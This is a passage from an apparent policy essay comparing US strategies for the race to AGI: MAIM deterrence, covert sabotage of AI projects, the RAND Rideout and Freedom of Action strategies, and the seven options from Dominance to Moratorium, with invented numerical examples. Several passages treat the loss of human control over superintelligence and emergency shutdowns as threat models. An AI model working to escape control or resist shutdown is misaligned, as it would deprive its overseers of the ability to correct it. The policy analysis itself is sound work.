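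The approaches can conflict. A country can't protect its data centers as fully as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology to calm a rival may make the rival better at attacking. Mueller therefore favors measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace attacks. He also advises the country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military, because an insecure rival might believe it.

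### Why covert sabotage weakens retaliation

Retaliation deters only attackers who expect their victim to identify them. In another invented example, a successful attack would bring the attacker 30 units of benefit, and retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. If the attacker uses missiles, the victim will know who fired them. If there is a 50 percent chance that the victim then retaliates, the expected harm is 50, and the attack is not worthwhile. If the attacker instead uses secret cyber sabotage and has only a 30 percent chance of being identified, the expected harm falls to 15, so the attack is worthwhile even though the victim is just as willing to retaliate.

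The victim may not know it was attacked. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while showing the operators normal readings. Iran was replacing broken machines before security researchers discovered the worm in 2010. AI training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so a saboteur could try to disguise an attack as a software bug. A lab could also wrongly blame a foreign government for a real bug.

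Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. If the secret attack in the example were worth only 10, the expected punishment of 15 would deter it. Covert sabotage is therefore most dangerous when a small intrusion can do a lot of damage, for example by corrupting a model without its developers noticing for months.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. This is true of the threat of damage. But they also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, which won't work if the rival mistakes the sabotage for a bug.

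### The Rideout strategy

Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger combined defense and deterrence in a strategy for the United States, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). The paper draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the 1950s, much of the American bomber force depended on a few bases, which RAND analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter warned a surprise attack could destroy. The United States later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can ride out the attack and then decide what to do, so it has less reason to fire at the first alarm.

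Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to ride out the transition to AGI in a similar way, whatever course it takes. Their strategy is mainly to make the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would not stop its work for long, and to develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons quickly, before they encourage aggression.

The table below shows what resilience could involve. The targets come from Mueller's chapter, and the measures and drawbacks illustrate his general advice.

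| Target | What would help it survive | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power supplies | Several sites that can take over each other's work, with backup power | Expensive equipment that often sits idle |
| AI models | Copies in separate places | More places for a spy to steal them from |
| Chip factories | Stockpiles, and suppliers in several countries | Stored chips soon go out of date |
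| Researchers | Protection from violence and blackmail, and teams that can replace each other | Less privacy and slower work |

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because a country can retaliate with missiles that survive an attack, while a surviving data center only lets it continue its AI work. Resilience therefore deters mainly by making an attack pointless, and the threat of punishment still has to come from the country's armed forces.

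Rideout could also discourage racing, because a country that can survive coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. In the earlier example based on Abraham and colleagues' race model, first place was worth 100 and second place 40, so a country that accelerated alone gained 18, more than the 10 it lost through the added danger. If better defenses raised the value of second place to 70, the gain would fall to 9, and neither of two cautious countries would still have a reason to accelerate.

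Resilience would slow the race only if it made second place more valuable for both countries. In that model, if the United States became resilient and China did not, China would still gain 18 by accelerating, and the best response to a rival that accelerates is to accelerate too. The United States would therefore benefit if China also felt able to survive coming second. American resilience alone would still reduce the damage from an attack, but it might not slow the race.

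Frelinger and Mueller propose that the government put more effort into avoiding disaster during the AI race, without trying to win it or restrict how fast American companies develop AI. Resilience would still take some money and engineers away from faster progress. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post about the strategy, says Frelinger and Mueller describe it as relatively low-cost, and objects that hardening, dispersal and new agencies could amount to an "innovation tax". If the four American companies planning to invest $650 billion in 2026 spent even 5 percent of it on resilience, that would come to more than $32 billion. Mueller acknowledges that private companies may resist such costs unless someone convinces them of the need.

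MAIM's supporters and Rideout's disagree about fortifying data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to be hard to disrupt. Both positions have Cold War precedents. Hardened missile silos added stability by making a surprise attack less useful, but strong missile defenses could be destabilizing because their owner might feel safe enough to attack.

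Fortifying a data center used for ordinary AI work removes a reason to attack, as hardening a missile silo does, but fortifying one used to build an AI that could disarm everyone else is more like building a missile shield. China might not know which kind of data center it was looking at, so Rideout would work better alongside some of the openness that Mazarr recommends. Protecting power grids and hospitals should cause little alarm.

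### If the first-mover advantage is real

Rideout is easiest to defend if the first country to build AGI gains only a brief lead, and hardest if China builds it first, uses it to automate AI research, and keeps extending its lead. *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that rideout might only postpone American decline in the second case.

Resilient data centers would then protect against an unlikely attack, since China would have little reason to bomb an industry it had already beaten. The United States would instead have to use weaker AI to counter Chinese weapons. Suppose China introduces a new type of weapon immediately and another every six months, while American engineers need nine months to counter each one and can work on only one at a time. After three years, the US would have countered four of the first six weapons, and the backlog would still be growing. Jackson's hope that a more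 resilient country could overtake the winner of the sprint would also fail, because it depends on the winner's advantage not compounding.

The United States would still have nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact, China could not conquer the US, but the US could still lose markets, allies and influence. Rideout would then have prevented the worst outcome but not defeat in the wider competition.

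The strategy fails completely if China's AI also overcomes nuclear deterrence. The AI Frontiers essay *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that high costs, more than the laws of physics, have kept countries from acquiring the means to disarm a nuclear rival. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI-run factories cut the interceptor's cost to $500,000, the defender could afford more interceptors than the attacker could afford missiles. The US would then need another way to retaliate, and might not find one in time.

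Rideout does better if the United States is the country with the lasting lead. China would then have more reason to attack while it still could, so protecting American data centers would be most valuable. Reassuring China would be hard because its fears would be justified.

In the worst case, a different strategy would have helped only if it had changed who got AGI first or what they could do with it. Rideout lets American companies keep working at full speed, so most of any delay it causes would come from building resilience. A one-month delay to American AGI would matter only if the race were decided by less than a month. An all-out race might save more time by skipping safety work, but it would also raise the chance of losing control of the AGI.

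Sabotage could change the outcome too, and this is the case MAIM was designed for. It would have to happen before China's lead became too large, which again requires good intelligence. According to the anonymous evaluation, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet propose a National Intelligence Center for AI to spot dangerous military uses early. These positions are compatible because satellites can see the tests that a new interceptor has to go through. Automated AI research might leave no such trace, so the center could miss a growing lead until the first weapons appeared.

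## Choosing a strategy under uncertainty

Rideout and MAIM would each work well in some futures and badly in others, and no government knows which future it will face. Mitre and Predd warned that remedies can conflict, but they did not compare whole strategies. Other RAND papers made that comparison between November 2025 and September 2026. The most ambitious, published in September 2026, is about how the United States should choose a strategy when it can't answer the most important questions about AI.

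### Six aims for a national strategy

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that plans such as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan concentrate on the technology and miss much of the challenge. They expect AI to change countries' relative power as an industrial revolution would, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. After surveying existing AI strategy documents, they offer six archetypal strategies, each simplified to pursue one aim.

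The table below follows *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote for the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. The table is therefore a better guide to the range of aims than to Mazarr and Agachi's exact views.

| Aim | Why it would help | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in AI technology | The other strategies weaken without it | Dependence on private capital, and open models that erode the lead |
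| Spread AI through the American economy | Past gains in power came from using inventions widely | Disruption for workers, and slow bureaucracies |
| Become the hub of the world's AI infrastructure | The hub shapes standards, and others depend on it | Foreign backlash, and subsidized Chinese alternatives |
| Make AI safe at home | Customers abroad prefer models they trust | Slower innovation, and countries that ignore US rules |
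| Share the benefits among Americans | Public trust supports every other aim | Inequality and political division |
| Share the benefits with the world | Other countries gain a reason to accept US leadership | Cost, and Chinese competition in poorer countries |

A government could pursue all six at once, and according to the same summary none is enough alone. They compete mostly for money and attention, though some conflict more directly. For example, a licensing system that makes models safer might also delay their use in hospitals.

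Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps, meaning ones worth taking however AI develops. In early 2026, Mazarr recommended five steps for the AI era, which a newsletter, RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, lists:

- build AI expertise in the public sector
- teach people throughout society about AI
- improve the information environment with AI and targeted laws
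- combine AI with reforms that cut government bureaucracy
- support uses of AI that widen opportunity

Most of these steps would pass the no-regret test. A civil service that understands AI is useful whether the technology advances quickly or slowly, and whether the government wants to promote or restrain it. Laws on information are more doubtful, because a badly written one could restrict legitimate speech. Even the safest step uses money that could have gone elsewhere, so "low-regret" would be a more accurate term.

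US representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, joined experts from RAND and elsewhere at the January 2026 meeting that the Federation of American Scientists described. The participants discussed no-regrets actions against misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

People who disagree about AI can often agree on steps such as training civil servants, because these steps don't settle their disagreement. Someone who wants to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and someone who wants to ban it can both support the training, but the government still has to decide whether to allow superintelligence.

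### What the opposing camps have in common

The March 2026 paper by Predd and colleagues tries to turn a polarized debate between two camps into work on concrete strategies. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes one camp as insisting on rapid progress and the other as seeing AI as a threat to human existence. According to the summary, Predd and colleagues argue that this debate obscures the more important question of how humanity can keep the ability to direct its own future.

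Predd and colleagues think this requires an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives. They think it also requires a global security architecture, meaning arrangements that keep rivals stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem. They consider the two interdependent because countries that expect an attack will put speed ahead of safety, and a country that can't control its own AI can't reliably promise others that the AI won't harm them.

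This pair gives those who fear China a reason to invest in security and those who fear AI a reason to invest in human control. The Fudan summary also notes that the United States and China share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity ..."

That shared interest is strongest when the danger comes from AI itself, since neither government wants machines to replace it. It is weaker when the danger comes from the other government, because either country could protect its own self-determination by getting AI powerful enough to end the other's.

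The two requirements also assume that people and very advanced AI can coexist. Someone who thinks superintelligence would inevitably escape human control would reject that assumption and want to prevent superintelligence instead of building an ecosystem around it. The September paper treats this as an open question, which lets it consider a much wider range of strategies.

### Seven strategies, from dominance to moratorium

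Outside RAND, *Superintelligence Strategy* had already compared three options in March 2025 (leaving AI companies alone, a moratorium, and an American monopoly) before recommending MAIM. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* includes versions of all three and adds four more. The account here follows Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026). The last column of the table contains inferences about what each strategy needs to succeed.

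| Strategy | Family | What the United States would do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Coexistence | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes | A lead is decisive, and the US can keep it |
| Co-Development | Coexistence | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China, sharing computing power and control | Rivals can verify each other's work |
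| Preparedness | Coexistence | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent testing and incident reports, and get ready to absorb accidents | Accidents stay small enough to survive |
| Moratorium | Denial | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | Nearly all capable states agree and comply |
| Deterrence | Denial | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Force works at an acceptable cost |
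| Continuity of Society | Denial | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements that could survive hostile AI | Some places remain defensible |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Let markets and rapid trial and error make AI safe | Companies can learn from mistakes before one is fatal |

"Coexistence" here means coexistence between people and AI, not between the United States and China. Dominance, the most hostile of the seven toward rival countries, therefore belongs to the same family as Co-Development, since both end with people living alongside very advanced AI.

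Unlike MAIM, deterrence in this list would have the United States stop its own frontier work as well as everyone else's. That might make its threats look less selfish, but the country would give up much of the benefit of being ahead.

Continuity of Society is a strategy for a world in which every attempt at prevention has failed and people cannot live with AI. Including it is useful because it makes officials consider what they would do if nothing else worked, though it looks extravagant beside the other strategies. In Vermeer's study, killing the last survivors was the hardest part of causing human extinction, so protected settlements could make extinction even harder.

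These seven strategies are much harder to combine than Mazarr and Agachi's six. A government can lead in AI while spreading its benefits, but it cannot halt and accelerate frontier development at once. It could still adopt some of the seven in sequence, for example by starting with Preparedness, moving to a Moratorium after a frightening accident, and turning to Deterrence if another state broke the agreement.

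### Five questions that decide between them

According to Clark, the choice depends on five uncertainties:

- **Danger proximity.** How soon will AI become so dangerous that its benefits no longer justify the risks?
- **Coexistence feasibility.** Can people and AI systems reach a stable relationship?
- **Restraint feasibility.** Can countries and companies cooperate to hold AI back?
- **Decisive strategic advantage.** Can one actor get far enough ahead to dictate terms to the rest?
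- **Suppression feasibility.** Can controls on technology stop AI programmes at home or abroad?

The table below sorts the answers by whether they favor racing or restraint. The paper links each answer to strategies, but in some rows the label "racing" or "restraint" is an inference from those strategies.

| Uncertainty | Answer that favors racing | Answer that favors restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Danger proximity | Danger is distant, or people are in more danger without advanced AI | Danger is close, so time to build defenses is valuable |
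| Coexistence feasibility | Feasible, so advanced AI is worth building | Infeasible, so the priority is to stop or survive it |
| Restraint feasibility | Infeasible, unless someone can impose restraint by force | Feasible, so cooperation is possible |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Achievable, and the US can keep it | Impossible, so winning matters less (inference) |
| Suppression feasibility | Infeasible, so a rival may press ahead while the US waits (inference) | Feasible, so the US can halt without letting others continue |

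The last row allows two strategies. A government that can suppress foreign programmes could use that power to enforce a halt (Deterrence) or to protect its own lead (Dominance). The choice between them depends on the answers about danger and coexistence.

The answers also affect one another. If people cannot coexist with superintelligence, the first country to build it gains no decisive advantage, because the AI, not the country, ends up in charge. Being ahead then matters only while the most advanced AI remains controllable.

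RAND's five questions give 32 combinations even if each is answered only yes or no, and real answers come in degrees. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on American strategy, tests policy in eight possible worlds defined by three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier. Intelligence agencies can investigate these questions more easily than RAND's. RAND's list is better suited to deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, because it covers whether people could live with the result.

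By September 2026, the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint after a series of incidents. Martin explains in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each might want everyone to slow down but refuse to go first.

Suppression by force looks difficult, for the reasons Mazarr gave in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Export controls, a milder form of suppression, can slow a programme without stopping it. RAND's yes-or-no question therefore leaves out an important middle case, in which the US can delay a rival by a year or two but not stop it.

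### Two contrasting cases

The two cases below are invented. Each takes one answer to every question and rules out the strategies that don't fit.

A case for racing assumes that danger is distant and that people can coexist with AI. It also assumes that countries cannot agree to hold back, that the first to build superintelligence gets a decisive advantage, that the United States can keep that advantage, and that export controls and sabotage are enough to suppress rivals.

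Moratorium and Co-Development fail because both need agreement. Deterrence is possible, but it would mean giving up a useful technology to avoid a distant danger. Continuity of Society is unnecessary. This leaves Preparedness, Acceleration and Dominance. Preparedness does little to secure the lead, and Acceleration leaves securing it to the market. If the government cares mainly about national advantage, it should choose Dominance.

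There is a case for restraint if danger is close, people cannot coexist with superintelligence, and countries can agree to hold back and check each other's compliance. The case also depends on nobody being able to gain a decisive advantage or suppress a determined state's programme.

Dominance, Co-Development, Preparedness and Acceleration all lead to AI that people cannot live with, so the government should reject them. Deterrence fails because force doesn't work. The government should choose a Moratorium, with some protected settlements as insurance. Members could detect a cheater but not stop one, so the halt would last only as long as every capable state thought it would endanger itself by cheating.

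Changing one answer can change the choice of strategy. If countries could not agree in the restraint case, only Continuity of Society would remain. If they could not agree but force did work, Deterrence would become the best hope.

If the racing case is changed so that danger is close, the United States would need time to make AI safe but could not get it through an agreement. It could try to gain that time by suppressing rivals, then slowing its own work and using its lead to do more testing. Dominance requires restraint in this case, because a government that kept racing after securing its lead would waste the lead's main advantage, which is time to make AI safe.

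This plan depends on the government slowing down. That might be difficult after years of treating speed as a matter of survival, especially if companies had invested on the assumption that they could keep going.

### The Freedom of Action strategy

Nobody can yet say with confidence which case the United States is in. RAND's September paper therefore recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, which spends money now so that the government can choose later. Clark lists its four parts:

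1. **A human-AI ecosystem.** The United States would invest in AI safety and in tools that keep people in control. It would also share the benefits of AI, prepare society for disruption and change the incentives of the people and companies developing AI.
2. **An AI security architecture.** It would learn to track the most advanced AI at home and abroad, including the computing power behind it. It would also develop ways to verify agreements and train people who could regulate the technology.
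3. **Adapted national security institutions.** It would overhaul existing agencies so that they can cope with AI and make use of it.
4. **The capacity to respond.** It would give decisionmakers better information, raise public understanding of AI, encourage uses of AI that help with the changes it brings, and write "break-glass" plans for crises.

The first two parts closely resemble the two requirements in the March paper by Predd and colleagues. The strategy also shares an aim with Rideout, which Frelinger and Mueller designed partly to preserve leaders' long-term options.

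A break-glass plan is for use only in an emergency, and officials prepare it in advance because they wouldn't have time to write it during one. It might state who can order a data center to shut down, what evidence they need, and how hospitals that depend on it would keep working. In the economic games that Sytsma reports, players named the playbooks they would want ready before social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control came under threat.

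Much of this capacity would lie outside the federal government. In a July 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson compares it with civil defense and with preparations for terrorism after 11 September 2001, and says individuals, companies, cities and states can all contribute. If a hospital can run for a week without its AI systems, both the hospital and a president deciding whether to order a shutdown have more options.

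Another invented example shows why choosing later can help. A government thinks the racing case and the restraint case are equally likely. If racing is right, racing has a value of 10 and holding back −10. If restraint is right, racing has a value of −100 and holding back 0. The government can instead prepare, find out which case it is in, and then choose, but preparing subtracts 3 from the value of the outcome.

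| Choice | If racing is right | If restraint is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race now | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Hold back now | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Prepare, learn, then choose | 7 | −3 | 2 |

Preparing is the best choice here, even though another option always turns out better in hindsight. It remains the best choice as long as the probability of the restraint case is between 3 and 85 percent, so two officials who disagree widely about that probability could both support it. Racing immediately is better below that range, and holding back immediately is better above it.

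These results assume that the government learns the truth. If it acts on information that is right 90 percent of the time, the average falls to −4, barely better than holding back now. At 80 percent, the average is −10, which is worse than holding back. Freedom of Action therefore depends heavily on its measures to improve the government's understanding of advanced AI. Without that understanding, the government would use resources to keep its options open and then choose badly between them.

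### Advantage and survival

According to Clark, Freedom of Action aims to secure American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with agency. These aims can conflict, because a strategy might make American victory much more likely while adding a small risk of a catastrophe for everyone.

RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* examines this conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Agent-neutral reasons apply to everyone, such as the reason to reduce suffering because it is bad. Agent-relative reasons depend on who has them, such as a president's duty to protect Americans, which comes from holding that office. Nagel argues that both kinds of reason are legitimate and that reasoning can't remove the tension between them.

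The paper holds that the risk of irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a leader may choose. A government could first discard any strategy for which this risk is too high, then choose the remaining strategy that best serves the country. For example, it might rule out Acceleration if it thought danger was close, however much that strategy would help against China.

This rule is a reasonable way to handle two aims, because a country must survive to benefit from any national advantage. The government must still decide how much risk is too much, and that limit is hard to apply when estimates of the risk range from almost zero to more than 50 percent. A supporter of racing might also use the rule to exclude a unilateral halt, since losing to an authoritarian rival could be irreversible.

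### Does waiting mean racing by default?

Companies will keep developing AI while the government waits to commit to a strategy. If nothing slows them, the United States is in practice following the Acceleration strategy.

Clark compares the United States to someone spending everything on a faster car with a better engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. Clark thinks the main lesson of RAND's paper is that the country needs to spend a lot of money preparing for further AI progress, even if it only wants to preserve its options.

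Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, develops AI, so it has an interest in how the government responds, and more public spending on AI could bring it business. But the comment criticizes the approach that leaves AI companies with the most freedom, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving. The comment's "nothing" is an exaggeration, since the government funds some work on AI safety.

RAND's strategy partly answers the objection. It would provide tools for monitoring computing power, verifying agreements and regulating AI, which Acceleration would not. A government would need these tools to stop racing, and would have little use for them if it intended only to race. But they would slow development only if a government chose to use them.

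In the earlier example, suppose that restraint is the right policy and that companies have a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe while the government is still learning. The average value of preparing then falls from 2 to −8, which is worse than holding back immediately. Preparing remains the better choice only if that chance is below 14 percent.

The government could reduce the danger by slowing the riskiest work while it learns more. If slowing added 2 to the loss when racing was right and removed the danger when restraint was right, the average loss would be 1. Keeping options open can therefore require some restraint, because a government can resume a paused programme but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

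How much such a slowdown would harm the United States depends on how close China is. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) disputes the argument that pacing American development would let China win, saying that it rests on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. If that is right, a delay of some months would do the United States little harm. The American lead in computing power also suggests this. However, a large lead might tempt Washington to try for Dominance, so restraint would be less risky but still not certain.

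The government also needs measures less drastic than a complete stop. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how the US government made two of the country's most capable AI models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The episode suggests that the government can interrupt a product already on sale. Controlling research inside a company is harder, because outsiders may not know it is happening. Officials who must choose between inaction and a worldwide shutdown are likely to wait too long, since the shutdown would harm everyone who relies on the model.

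One remedy is to decide in advance what evidence would change the strategy. For example, the government could announce that it will limit training runs once AI can do nearly all AI research without people. A published rule would be harder to ignore than a general promise to act when necessary, and it would give companies time to prepare. It could still fail if that level of capability were hard to detect, as critics of MAIM warn, or if leaders found reasons to move the threshold once AI reached it.

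### Options that expire

Some options will disappear while the government waits. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave for a safe superintelligence to solve later. They argue against leaving them all, partly because some challenges arise early and some windows of opportunity close early.

A Moratorium is probably one of the options that expire. Compliance is easiest to verify while training a dangerous model requires a huge, conspicuous data center. Suppose such a model needs 100,000 chips today, the number needed halves every year, and inspectors can watch every site with more than 10,000 chips. After a little over three years, developers could train the model at a site too small to be inspected. If the verification tools took four years to develop, the option would expire before the government could use it.

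Co-Development may also become harder with time. While two countries don't know which will be ahead, each has a reason to share control as insurance against losing. Once one has a clear lead, it has less to gain from sharing. Suppression weakens as rivals learn to make their own chips, and Continuity of Society takes years of construction, so a government could not wait until a crisis to start it.

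Waiting can create options too. Researchers may invent better inspection methods, and an accident may persuade governments to negotiate after they had refused. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training, which it had not done over its earlier worries. But relying on accidents is dangerous, because the accident that persuades everyone may also do the most damage.

Pursuing one strategy can rule out another. A campaign to cripple Chinese AI would make China less willing to join a consortium, while pooling computing power with China would make American Dominance much harder. No government can therefore keep all seven strategies equally available. If a government describes its preparations to a rival as neutral while increasing its own lead, the rival may reasonably conclude that the government has already chosen a strategy.

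Freedom of Action partly answers this objection by proposing that the government spend money early, before it knows which strategy it will need. Whether this works depends on what the government funds first. Ding's "diffusion marathon" for RAND assumes there are decades to adapt, but there may be only a few years to work on verification, so the government should fund verification before slower reforms of the bureaucracy.

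Companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on faster AI without government encouragement, which keeps Acceleration available and helps with Dominance. But they have little commercial reason to build an inspection system for a treaty that might halt their own work. So a government that divided its money equally among the seven strategies would still be far better prepared to race than to halt AI development.
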